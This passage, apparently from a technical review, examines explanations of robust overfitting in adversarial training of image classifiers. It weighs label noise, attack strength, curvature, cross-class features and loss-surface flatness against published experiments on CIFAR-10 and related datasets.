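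These results are about classifiers that fit every label, which adversarial training partly prevents. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 9,000 images, an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. The network therefore apparently still fitted most of the random labels.

Labelling mistakes probably explain little of robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. They are rare, and the dataset contains the same ones at every perturbation budget, yet robust overfitting disappears when the budget is small. They could still contribute, because fitting each mistake could do more damage at a larger budget.

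### One-hot labels that ask for too much confidence

Dong and colleagues instead blame the training target, which they explicitly distinguish from errors in the dataset. Training with one-hot labels pushes the network to give the true class probability one on every version of the image that the attack can reach. Some images lie close to the decision boundary, and a classifier should be less confident on the worst-case versions of these. Late in training the network memorizes the one-hot labels anyway, and robust test accuracy falls.

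Dong and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for the hypothesis that wrong labels cause robust overfitting. The overfitting is absent at small perturbation budgets, and the same images are hard for different networks. Both findings would also fit an account in which hard examples do harm for some other reason, because neither tests whether the label is wrong for the attacked image. In a separate experiment, they replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily until training no longer converged. Noisy labels therefore widen the gap, at least when the noise is this crude.

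### From a shifted label to label noise

Dong, Liu and Shang developed the idea into an argument with four steps:

1. Every image has a true label distribution, which is the probability of each class given that image. The attack shifts it, usually away from the original class.
2. Training copies the original label to the attacked image.
3. The copied label no longer matches the true distribution, and this mismatch amounts to label noise.
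4. Label noise makes the trained network depend more on the accidents of its training set, so training for long does harm.

The total variation distance measures the mismatch as half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. By a standard inequality, the label noise, meaning the expected share of labels that disagree with the true ones, is at least the average distance.

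Their example is a symmetric shift with ten classes and a photograph that is certainly a cat. After the attack, the probability of "cat" is 0.9, and the other nine classes share the remaining 0.1 equally, about 0.011 each. The copied label still gives "cat" probability one. The differences are 0.1 for "cat" and about 0.011 for each of the other nine classes, which add up to 0.2, and half of that is 0.1. If the attack did this to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it would be equivalent to about 5,000 noisy labels.

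The comparison with 5,000 ordinary mistakes is somewhat misleading, however, because "cat" is still by far the most likely class for the attacked photograph. A network that fits the copied label exactly will be overconfident but will choose the right class. Robust accuracy falls only if overconfidence on the training images causes wrong predictions on other images, and the example doesn't show how it would.

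### The lower bound

For a less artificial case, Dong, Liu and Shang prove a lower bound on the share of noisy labels, $p_e$. It holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

The positive term grows with the budget ε, because a larger change to the image can shift its label probabilities further. It also grows as the data quality $q$ falls, where $q$ is the average true probability of the assigned label on clean images and equals 1 if every clean image is unambiguous. When an image is certain to be a cat, the probability of "cat" is at its maximum, where the slope is zero, so a small step barely changes it. For an ambiguous image, the probability is below its maximum and the slope is steeper, so the same step changes it more.

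The remaining quantities in that term are $L$, which limits how fast the probability of the true class can change as the image changes, and $\sigma_m$, the smallest curvature of that probability. More curvature makes the slope steeper away from the maximum, so the probability drops more under attack.

The other two terms are subtracted. The term with $\sigma_M$, the largest curvature, allows for the possibility that the probability bends back up along the way. The last term allows for chance variation in a training set of $N$ images. At 95% confidence, it is 0.006 for 50,000 images and 0.019 for 5,000.

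This agrees with the observations that robust overfitting fades at small budgets and on easy images. The bound is a much weaker measure of how much noise there is. It grows with ε only up to a point, after which the squared term makes the guarantee shrink, though the noise itself need not shrink. If $q$ is 1, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing, so it doesn't cover the cat example, where the clean image's label was certain. With $q$ at 0.9 and a budget of 8/255, the positive term is about 0.0016 times $\sigma_m/L$. With 50,000 images, $\sigma_m/L$ would have to be about 4 to cancel the deduction for chance, and nobody knows the true label distribution of real photographs well enough to measure that ratio.

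The curvature assumption is also awkward. The proof starts from the nearest input where the original class has probability one. The probability is at its maximum there, so its slope is zero, and the curvature between that input and the image sets a minimum slope at the image. But Dong, Liu and Shang define $\sigma_m$ as the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives and assume it is positive, which would make the probability curve upward in every direction, whereas it curves downward around a maximum. Reading $\sigma_m$ as the absolute size of the curvature removes the contradiction, but the assumption remains strong. It requires some curvature in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image, even though slightly changing one background pixel presumably leaves the label probabilities unchanged.

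So far the attack has used the true label probabilities, which no real attack has. A further theorem covers attacks on a trained network by bounding how far its predictions can be from the true distribution. The bound depends on how many balls, each at least as wide as the budget allows, are needed to cover the training images. If nearly every image needs its own ball, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, and the theorem again guarantees nothing. The inference from mismatch to noise is therefore sound, but how much mismatch occurs in a real training run is an open question.

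### Two controls

Experiments support the argument better than the bound does. Dong, Liu and Shang took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, attacked each one once using an adversarially trained network, and kept the original labels. They then trained a WRN-28-5 on this fixed set with no further attacks. When the perturbations were fairly large, such as 16/255, the network clearly overfitted, and its test error later went through a second descent. The network didn't overfit when trained on the same images without perturbations.

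Overfitting of this kind can occur even when the attack doesn't change from epoch to epoch and the attack and network aren't optimized against each other, as is the case here.

The other control replaced the attack with Gaussian noise, which should make an image harder to see without pushing it towards another class. The network didn't overfit, even at a radius of 80/255, which was chosen to make the test error comparable. Overfitting therefore depends on the direction of the perturbation.

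The direction of a perturbation could matter for reasons other than its effect on the true label. Unlike Gaussian noise, an attack also adds patterns that a network can learn from, whether or not they would change how a person labels the image. A more direct test would use images whose true label distribution is known. Dong, Liu and Shang built such a set by blending each CIFAR-10 image with one from another class and keeping only the original label. But they used it to study how soft labels could correct the mismatch, and didn't report whether a larger mismatch made overfitting worse.

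### Does a change of 8/255 alter the true label?

The argument depends on attacked images having different label probabilities from the originals, but people usually see no difference at 8/255. If every viewer would still answer "cat", it is unclear what the missing 10% refers to.

Distances between images support this objection. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the l-infinity distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one of a different class. The smallest was 0.212, about seven times the usual budget of 0.031. An attacked training image therefore stays within 0.031 of its original and at least 0.181 from every training image of another class. They also proved that when classes are this well separated, a classifier that compares the input's distances to each class is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.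 One-hot labels on attacked images therefore don't contradict one another, and a network could in principle satisfy them all.

However, pixel distance is a poor guide to what an image shows, because an attack can make a deer look like a horse without bringing it near any particular horse in the dataset. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacks change what people see. AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255, had made their best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three people and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the originals. Every person did at least 21% worse on the attacked images. Under a rule based on the four sets of answers, 727 of the attacked images no longer fitted their labels. Some of these showed no clear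 object, and on 39% of the 727, at least two of the three people made the same mistake as the network.

The study is small, and all three viewers belonged to the research team. The network was also unusually robust, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and attacks on robust networks mislead people more than attacks on ordinary ones. Most experiments on robust overfitting use weaker networks, so attacks may produce fewer images that no longer fit their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary signs that attacks during training also produce these mislabeled images.

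It is less disputed that larger perturbations can change what people see in an image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that earlier work found l-infinity perturbations of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. It also describes a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, while random noise of the same size has no meaning to a viewer. The Gaussian control relies on this difference between random noise and meaningful changes of the same size.

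The objection therefore holds for most images, but not all. In the human study, the label no longer fit about 7% of the whole test set. This is roughly as much noise as in the cat example, but it is concentrated in a minority of images instead of spread evenly over all of them. That is consistent with Dong and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, in which only images near the boundary have unsuitable labels.

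Their version can also be stated without reference to human viewers. They write that a network has difficulty being confident over the whole region around an image, which is a claim about what networks can learn. A label could be correct for every perturbed copy and still be too hard for a given network to generalize from. In that case, "label noise" is a loose name for the problem, and the theorems about true label distributions no longer apply.

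### Overfitting with no noise at all

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, show that robust overfitting can occur without label noise. Their simplest example is linear regression. Each input $x$ has $d$ independent Gaussian entries, and its label is exactly $\langle\theta^*, x\rangle$, a weighted sum of those entries whose true weight vector $\theta^*$ has length one. There are fewer training examples than dimensions, so many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent converges to the shortest of them.

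The attack may move $x$ only at right angles to $\theta^*$, so every perturbed input keeps its correct label.

The learned weights have a part along $\theta^*$ and a part at right angles to it. Call the squared error in the first part $P$ and the squared length of the second part $O$. All of $O$ is a mistake, since the true weights have nothing in those directions. The expected squared error under an l-2 attack is

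$$R_\epsilon = P + (1+\epsilon^2)\,O + \sqrt{\tfrac{8\epsilon^2}{\pi}\,O\,(P+O)}$$

Without an attack, this is $P + O$, so the two kinds of error count equally. An attack makes $O$ count for more, because it can exploit only the directions in which the model has weight and the truth has none.

Fitting the training data exactly requires a good deal of this useless weight. A ridge penalty, which is an l-2 penalty of strength λ, shrinks both parts. It has much the same effect as stopping gradient descent early. With twice as many dimensions as training examples, their formulas give these errors for large datasets:

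| Training | $P$ | $O$ | Error without attack | Error under attack, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit (λ → 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.31 |
| Ridge penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 1.15 |

The exact fit does better on clean inputs but worse under attack, much like a network at the end of a CIFAR-10 run, when clean accuracy remains high but robust accuracy has fallen.

The regression model trains on clean inputs, but Donhauser and colleagues also studied adversarial training, using a linear classifier and l-infinity attacks. Ordinary training attacks with a budget of 0.1 could push about 8% of the training inputs across the true boundary, making their labels wrong. This could not happen when the attacks had to stay parallel to the boundary. The classifier overfitted in both cases, and removing the label noise barely changed its robust error.

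This is strong evidence against the claim that robust overfitting always comes from label noise. Its implications for deep networks are less clear. The proofs rely on an exact formula for the worst attack, which exists only for linear models. The only evidence from networks is one experiment in which early stopping helped shallow networks tell 1s from 3s in a cleaned-up MNIST. Overfitting also raised the linear classifier's clean error, which doesn't usually happen on CIFAR-10. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) adds that these results concern particular exact fits and leave open whether others would be more robust. Label noise could still account for part of the robust overfitting in deep networks, but its presence in the training data doesn't show that it is the cause.

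### Adding label noise on purpose

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NoiLIn*, reduced robust overfitting by adding label noise, which should make overfitting worse if noisy labels cause it. At the start of each epoch, their method replaces a random share of the training labels with wrong ones. The share starts at 5% and rises whenever robust accuracy on validation images declines, up to a maximum of 60%. On a ResNet-18, this cut the fall in accuracy under AutoAttack from 4.79 points to 0.81.

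One reply is that these flips differ from fixed noise. The method draws new ones every epoch, so no wrong label lasts long enough for the network to memorize it. The network instead learns from the average label. If 10% of the labels flip evenly among nine other classes, the average target is 0.9 for the true class and 0.011 for each of the rest. This matches the distribution of the attacked cat, so on this view the flips correct the overconfident label.

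If that were all, setting the target to this average from the start (label smoothing) should work just as well. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried it, with these accuracies under AutoAttack, in per cent:

| Training labels | Best | Last | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 48.09 | 43.30 | 4.79 |
| Smoothed by 10%, attack uses one-hot labels | 48.60 | 43.44 | 5.16 |
| Smoothed by 10%, attack uses them too | 48.44 | 44.59 | 3.85 |
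| Smoothed by the same rising amounts as the flips | 48.68 | 45.23 | 3.45 |
| Random flips, new every epoch | 48.74 | 47.93 | 0.81 |

Smoothing had much less effect than flipping, even with the same average target, so most of the effect of flipping must come from the randomness itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that changing labels give the network more varied training data. The label-noise account can explain why smoothing does so little, since the true distribution differs from image to image and a uniform correction ignores this. Soft labels from a trained network do reduce the fall in robust accuracy much further. But the account doesn't explain why flips work when they are just as uniform as smoothing.

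Fixed label noise can also help, at least in a linear model. Donhauser and colleagues flipped a fixed share of the training labels once and found that a moderate amount lowered the robust error of an unpenalized classifier. With enough wrong labels, the classifier can't fit them all perfectly and no longer ends at the extreme solution that generalizes badly under attack. A well-chosen ridge penalty always did better, so the flips were only a crude way to limit overfitting.

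Random flips may work in deep networks for the same reason. They also helped when up to half of the dataset's labels were already wrong, as one would expect if flipping mainly prevents memorization. Zhang, Xu and colleagues concede that their explanation of the benefit is only intuitive.

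## The attacker, the loss and the features as causes

Hard examples and unsuitable labels are properties of the training data. Six other explanations of robust overfitting concern the training process: how well the attack works, how closely the network can fit attacked images, which losses drive the attack and the fitting, and which features the network ends up using.

### An attack that weakens during training

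Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Overfitting or Underfitting?* that the attack used in training causes robust overfitting. Every weight update lowers the loss on attacked images. It can do so by making the network more robust, or merely by making the training attack less effective. The usual procedure does not strengthen the attack in response.

The robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM fell from 44.36% at epoch 20 to 0% at epoch 21, measured under 20-step PGD. The strength of the FGSM perturbations was measured by applying them to a second network, trained separately with PGD. At epoch 21 the perturbations suddenly did no more damage than random noise.

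With one-step training, robust accuracy collapsed to zero within one epoch. This is catastrophic overfitting, so the experiment provides little evidence about robust overfitting. With PGD training, robust accuracy fell more gradually, from 47.43% at epoch 30 to 31.71% at epoch 200. Li and colleagues take the smaller fall as a sign that a better attack helps, but the sudden collapse and the gradual fall are different kinds of failure.

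There is some evidence that PGD weakens too. In a network trained with 5-step PGD, the gap between the loss under 20-step PGD and the loss under the training attack kept growing. *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization* (Li and Spratling, 2022) likewise reports that 10-step PGD became less effective relative to 50-step PGD, without any catastrophic overfitting.

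This weakening does not seem to explain the fall in robust test accuracy, because even a stronger attack fails on most of the late network's training images. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked a PGD-trained ResNet-18 with 20 steps and twice the usual perturbation budget. The attack succeeded on 78.38% of the training images at epoch 60 but on only 34.86% at epoch 1,000. The network had therefore become much more robust on those images, and had not just learned to evade a weak attack. Dong, Liu and Shang's network also overfitted when trained on a fixed set of attacked images, where the attack could not weaken.

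Li and colleagues propose a training method, APART, that learns the attack's starting point and step sizes by raising the loss. It also perturbs the inputs of blocks inside the network. APART largely avoided the fall in robust accuracy late in training. After 30 epochs it reached 49.30% robust accuracy, against 47.43% for PGD training, in under a quarter of the time. Without the internal perturbations it reached 46.35%, so a better attack on the image can't explain the whole gain.

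### A network that outgrows the attack

Wang and colleagues think the learning-rate drop upsets a balance between the attack and the weight updates. They build on a proposal by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the class but that a small perturbation can alter. In their account, robust overfitting develops in three steps:

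1. At a high learning rate, the attack adds faint dog patterns to a training image of a cat, and the network answers "dog". It can't fit such images closely enough to correct the mistake.
2. After the drop, the network fits them and answers "cat". It has now learned to associate some dog patterns with cats.
3. To turn a test image of a dog into a "cat", the attack can add more of these same dog patterns, which are easy to find from a picture of a dog.

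This explanation makes a more specific prediction than most explanations of robust overfitting do. If the network often mistook attacked training cats for dogs before the learning rate dropped, it should more often mistake attacked test dogs for cats afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between these two kinds of error, across pairs of classes, grew after the drop and was almost absent when they kept the learning rate constant. Successful attacks on test images also contained fewer patterns of the wrong class late in training, as judged by the network from epoch 60.

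They also varied the learning rate directly. Robust accuracy didn't fall at a constant rate of 0.1, but lowering the rate caused a fall at every epoch they tried. Smaller reductions in the rate did less harm, as these AutoAttack accuracies show. The networks are ResNet-18s whose weights are running averages over the later part of training.

| Learning rate divided by | Best | Final | Fall in points |
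|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.89% | 43.83% | 6.06 |
| 4 | 50.38% | 46.95% | 3.43 |
| 1.5 | 50.81% | 50.58% | 0.23 |
| 1.3 | 50.80% | 50.75% | 0.05 |

Strengthening the attack should also restore the balance. When Wang and colleagues raised the training perturbation budget to 12/255 and used more attack steps after the learning-rate drop, the fall in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last shrank to 3.33 points, and the best robust accuracy rose to 50.99%. At 16/255 the fall was only 1.05 points, but clean accuracy at the best checkpoint was down to 69.51%.

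The account has difficulty explaining robust overfitting that occurs without a drop in the learning rate. Wang and colleagues can explain it under smooth schedules, which also end at a low rate and produced the same pattern of errors. Their explanation doesn't cover Dong, Liu and Shang's WRN-28-5, which overfitted at a constant rate of 0.1 with no weight decay. A drop also doesn't always cause much overfitting. On the standard schedule, MobileNetV2, a compact network, lost only 0.74 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, while a VGG-16 lost 4.53.

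The learning rate is therefore probably one of several settings that determine how closely a network can fit attacked images. The idea of a lost balance could still be right in this broader form, but it is harder to refute, because a network that overfits has by definition fitted its training images well.

### Clean images and the clean loss

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to the original images rather than the perturbations. Their experiment follows up the 2022 work on small-loss examples. From epoch 100 onwards, they took training images with a loss under attack below 1.5 and either kept them as usual, removed them, or removed only their perturbations. Robust overfitting fell greatly when they removed the images but remained severe when they removed only the perturbations.

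Yu and colleagues conclude that the network learns image features that withstand attack on the training set but not on the test set. As training continues, the gap widens between how well the network fits the training images and the test images, so more of the features it learns are of this kind.

But removing the perturbations is not a neutral change. It turns part of the run into ordinary training, which on its own produces networks with almost no robustness, so accuracy under attack could fall for that reason alone. The perturbations clearly matter in a second experiment, where Yu and colleagues varied the budget for small-loss images only:

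| Budget for small-loss images | Best, AutoAttack | Final, AutoAttack | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/255 | 45.17% | 36.61% | 8.56 |
| 8/255 | 47.74% | 41.42% | 6.32 |
| 16/255 | 49.11% | 46.24% | 2.87 |
| 24/255 | 46.86% | 44.63% | 2.23 |

They describe robust overfitting as almost absent at budgets such as 16/255, though a fall of 2.87 points remains. The results show that training on small-loss images does harm and that stronger perturbations reduce it, but not that the original images alone are the cause.

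Li and Spratling reach a related conclusion by splitting the loss under attack into two parts:

$$\ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \big[\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\big]$$

The adversarial loss is the clean loss plus the increase caused by the attack. One explanation is that the clean loss causes robust overfitting. In ordinary training, which minimizes only the clean loss, the increase caused by the attack also grows faster on test images than on training images. Robust accuracy stays near zero throughout ordinary training, so no fall is visible.

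To test this, they subtracted a share α of the clean loss during FGSM training. The larger α was, the smaller the gap between the losses on attacked training and test images. However, a smaller gap doesn't mean a smaller fall in accuracy, and with the subtraction, fitting the training images lowers the objective much less. With α = 1, a network that gave every image the same probabilities would have an objective of zero.

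The second half of their argument is that training on attacked images implicitly penalizes large gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels, because a perturbation raises the loss more where the gradient is larger. As the loss surface becomes more curved, PGD finds less effective perturbations and this penalty weakens.

Adding an explicit penalty on the gradient to PGD training reduced the fall under AutoAttack from 6.08 points to 4.55. Li and Spratling's own method, which penalizes changes in the logits between the clean and attacked image, reduced it to 3.62 points and raised the best accuracy from 46.50% to 48.73%. Steepness seems to be part of the problem, but more than half of the fall remained with either method.

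Evidence on curvature also comes from activation functions, which each unit in a network applies to its input. The usual one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) compares ReLU with four smooth functions. The table lists the four from most to least curved, as measured by their largest second derivative, with ReLU, which has a kink, as the baseline. Robust accuracies are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD.

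| Activation | Training images, final | Test images, best | Test images, final | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 82.46% | 51.06% | 49.25% | 1.81 |
| LiSHT | 92.27% | 50.31% | 47.21% | 3.10 |
| GeLU | 65.45% | 50.15% | 49.31% | 0.84 |
| Mish | 57.00% | 49.62% | 49.18% | 0.44 |
| SiLU | 56.15% | 49.41% | 48.91% | 0.50 |

The less curved activation functions overfitted less, but they also fitted the training images far less well. On CIFAR-10, the SiLU network's final accuracy was no higher than the ReLU network's. On CIFAR-100, the two networks peaked at nearly the same accuracy, but the SiLU network finished at 24.29% and the ReLU network at 18.81%.

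Singla and colleagues also tried a version of SiLU with adjustable curvature. Raising the curvature widened the final robust generalization gap from 1.76 to 38.57 points, but it also raised final robust test accuracy from 45.24% to 50.63%. Low curvature therefore seems to narrow the gap mainly by limiting how closely the network fits the training data. This agrees with Li and Spratling's concern about curvature but isn't evidence that the clean loss causes robust overfitting.

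### The attacker's objective

Robey and colleagues trace robust overfitting to the use of cross-entropy in the attack. Adversarial training aims to reduce the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Gradient methods can't work with this error because it jumps between the two values, so adversarial training substitutes a smooth loss that is an upper bound on it. Training the network to lower this bound forces the error down, but an attack that raises the bound doesn't necessarily raise the error, so it can miss an adversarial example. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* repeats the argument and calls the use of the same loss for the network and the attack a fundamental flaw.

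Their solution gives the attack a different objective, so that training is no longer a zero-sum game in which one side's loss is the other's gain. For a wrong class $j$ and the true class $y$, the attack raises the negative margin

$$M_j(\delta) = f_\theta(x+\delta)_j - f_\theta(x+\delta)_y$$

where $f_\theta$ gives the logits. A positive value means that class $j$ has overtaken the true class. The attack, called BETA (best targeted attack), works as follows:

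1. Start a separate perturbation for every wrong class.
2. Take gradient steps that raise each perturbation's own margin, projecting back into the budget after every step.
3. Keep the perturbation with the largest margin.

The network then trains on that image with ordinary cross-entropy. If the largest possible margin is zero or below, no perturbation within the budget can raise another class's score above that of the correct class. This guarantee holds only for the exact maximum, which gradient steps may miss. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes, so ten-step BETA needs about nine times as many gradients as ten-step PGD.

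Robey and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 with PGD and another with BETA. Under 10-step PGD, the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy fell from 46.74% at the best checkpoint to 39.90% at the last, while the BETA-trained network's fell from 45.67% to 45.39%. The difference was much smaller under APGD, where the PGD-trained network lost 1.74 points and the BETA-trained network lost 0.20. The exact sizes of these falls are uncertain because the overfitted PGD network was more accurate under APGD than under PGD, although APGD is normally the stronger attack.

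The fall in accuracy does disappear with BETA, but that doesn't establish what caused it. Cross-entropy is an equally loose bound from the first epoch, so its looseness can't by itself explain why accuracy rises for 100 epochs and then declines. BETA also replaces one search with nine, so nine cross-entropy searches, each aimed at a different wrong class, would have been a useful control.

### Features that several classes share

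Wei and colleagues study what changes inside the network between the best and final checkpoints. They distinguish features specific to one class from cross-class features, such as wheels, which cars and lorries share. Their measure uses the last layer, which computes the logit of class $i$ as a weighted sum of internal features, $\sum_k g_k(x)\,W_{ik}$. The terms of this sum form an attribution vector, which records how much each feature contributes to the logit.

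Wei and colleagues average these vectors over the attacked test images of each class and compute the cosine similarity between every two classes. Suppose wheels, roof and cargo bed contribute (3, 4, 0) to "car" and (3, 0, 4) to "lorry". The similarity is 9/25, or 0.36. If the contribution of wheels drops to 1 for both classes, the similarity falls to 1/17, or about 0.06. The class attribution similarity (CAS) is the sum of the positive similarities over all ordered pairs of different classes, so it is at most 90 for ten classes.

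With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CAS rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. At 2/255, where robust overfitting is slight, the best and final checkpoints hardly differed in CAS. At 16/255, CAS peaked at only 17.5 before falling to 8.4. Similar declines appeared on CIFAR-100, under the l-2 norm and in a vision transformer.

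They argue that one-hot labels penalize features shared between classes. Wheels help to tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the logit for "lorry". Early in training, the benefit outweighs the penalty. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features exclusive to cars. It then has less evidence left for identifying a car when an attack disrupts those exclusive features.

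A linear model with three classes supports part of this. Each class has one exclusive feature and shares one feature with each of the other two. Above a certain perturbation budget, adversarial training gives the shared features zero weight, even though increasing that weight, up to the weight on the exclusive features, would make the model more likely to classify correctly under attack. But the theorems compare trained classifiers at different budgets, so they don't show that a network first learns shared features and then drops them.

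CAS is also an imperfect guide to robustness. At 8/255, the final network had a much lower CAS than the network at epoch 10, yet it was more robust. CAS also dropped to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, so a drop in CAS may accompany a loss of robustness whatever the cause. Networks trained with soft labels from a teacher network kept their CAS and most of their robustness. That fits the hypothesis, but soft labels could also help in other ways.

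### Compatible accounts and opposite predictions

Several of these explanations are compatible. A network that closely fits attacked images could both learn the false associations Wang and colleagues describe and drop the shared features Wei and colleagues describe. It would do so while fitting images that had fooled it for much of training, which agrees with the evidence on hard examples. The weakening penalty Li and Spratling describe could make such fitting easier. Their emphasis on the clean loss is also consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that the fall was largest when small-loss images had no perturbation.

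Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to patterns that the attack adds, but Yu and colleagues' experiment points the other way. If those patterns caused the harm, removing the perturbations from small-loss images should have reduced the fall in robustness, but it made the fall larger. Wang and colleagues' account can be right only if the switch to clean images destroyed robustness in a different way, which the experiment can't rule out.

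Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both consider the attack too weak for the network late in training, but their explanations imply different remedies. If PGD searches badly, as Li and colleagues suggest, a better search within the same budget should be enough. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the budget has become too small for the network, in which case the attack needs a larger one. They increased the number of steps and the budget together, so their result doesn't show which explanation is right. However, the late network resists attacks with a doubled budget on its training images, which favours their explanation.

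Robey and colleagues' claim conflicts most directly with the learning-rate experiments. If cross-entropy attacks were sufficient to cause robust overfitting, it would occur whatever the learning rate, but it almost vanished when the learning-rate drop was small. BETA training avoided robust overfitting on a schedule where PGD training overfitted right after the first learning-rate drop. So neither a cross-entropy attack nor a large learning-rate drop is sufficient on its own.

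## Flatness and adversarial weight perturbation

Another explanation of robust overfitting concerns the flatness of the loss surface around the trained weights. The surface is flat if small changes to the weights raise the loss under attack only a little, and sharp if they raise it a great deal.

Flatness could matter because training images and test images give slightly different loss surfaces. Suppose a network with a single weight can settle at either of two solutions. At the first, the training loss is 0.10 and rises by 50*d*² when the weight moves a distance *d*; at the second, it is 0.15 and rises by only 2*d*². If the test surface has the same shape but is shifted sideways by 0.1, the test losses are 0.60 and 0.17. The first, sharper solution has a lower training loss but a much higher test loss, as in robust overfitting.

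### Weights and inputs

Flatness with respect to the weights means that the loss on attacked images rises little when the weights change. This differs from smoothness with respect to the input. Adversarial training directly limits how much the loss rises when an image changes. The attack chooses a separate perturbation for each image, but a change to the weights affects every image at once.

Some authors also use "flatness" to describe the loss as a function of the input. Li and Li use what they call global flatness to bound how much the loss under attack can differ between training data and new data. Global flatness is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels within the perturbation budget, averaged over the data distribution. They argue that adversarial training keeps this gradient small around the training images but not elsewhere. Their bound multiplies global flatness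 by $N^{-1/(D+2)}$, where $N$ is the number of training images and $D$ is the number of values in each. For CIFAR-10 this factor is 0.996, so 50,000 training images hardly tighten the bound.

Flatness and adversarial robustness are only loosely connected. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that flatness implies robustness close to an image but not further away. They also found that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

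### Measuring flatness

Let $\rho(\theta)$ be the average loss under attack for a network with weights $\theta$. Adversarial training minimizes this loss on the training images.

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang choose a random direction $d$ and plot $\rho(\theta + \alpha d)$ against the distance $\alpha$. At every distance, they rerun the PGD attack on the images using the moved weights. Earlier studies attacked the images once, with the original weights, and used the same perturbed images throughout. Perturbations made for the original network are less effective against the moved one, so the measured loss rises too little and the surface looks too flat. Wu and colleagues think this is why earlier studies found no link between flatness and robust generalization.

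The distance also has to be relative to the size of the weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But a step of fixed length becomes ten times smaller relative to the first of these layers and ten times larger relative to the second, so the same classifier could look flat or sharp. Wu and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the random direction for each filter (the group of weights that computes one channel) so that its part in that filter is as long as the filter. Ten random directions gave curves of very similar shape.

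*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) shows that a flatness measure can mislead when it is not corrected for the scale of the weights. One such measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which gives the curvature in the most curved direction. For a PGD-trained network, scaling the weights up reduced this eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505, and scaling them down raised it to 7,936, but neither changed the network's robustness.

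Another drawback of the Hessian is that the worst perturbation of each image changes with the weights, and an exact Hessian of the adversarial loss would have to include this effect. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) avoids Hessian measures for this reason and plots the loss along rescaled directions instead.

### The surface sharpens after the peak

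Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the standard set-up and plotted the loss surface every 20 epochs. The surface was flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103 and became sharper as training continued. By epoch 200, robust accuracy was about 84% on the training images and 43% on the test images. The same thing happened with a VGG-19 and a WRN-34-10, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, and under the l-2 norm.

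With smoother learning-rate schedules, the loss surface also sharpened and the gap also widened, but later, after about epoch 120 with the cosine schedule and epoch 175 with the cyclic one. By the schedules' formulas, the learning rate had then fallen to about 0.035 and 0.042, respectively. (The paper prints 0.34 and 0.16, but the cosine schedule never goes above 0.1.) The two rates are close, which fits Rice and colleagues' suspicion that overfitting starts once the learning rate falls below some threshold.

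Wu and colleagues write that the surface becomes sharper immediately after the gap begins to widen. If sharpness caused the gap to widen, the surface should sharpen first. But plots 20 epochs apart can't show which change came first, only that both happen at roughly the same time.

### Comparing training methods

Plots are hard to compare across networks, so Stutz and colleagues replaced them with two numbers. The first is the average rise in loss for random changes $v$ to the weights, and the second is the largest rise for any such change:

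$$\mathbb{E}_v[\rho(\theta+v)]-\rho(\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_v \rho(\theta+v)-\rho(\theta)$$

In each layer $l$, the change satisfies $\|v_l\|\le\xi\|\theta_l\|$, so rescaling layers against each other has no effect. For the average, they used ten random changes with ξ = 0.5, half the size of the weights. For the worst case, they searched for the most harmful change with ξ = 0.00075. In the PGD-trained network, the worst-case changes raised the loss by 6.48, compared with 1.21 for random changes more than 600 times as large.

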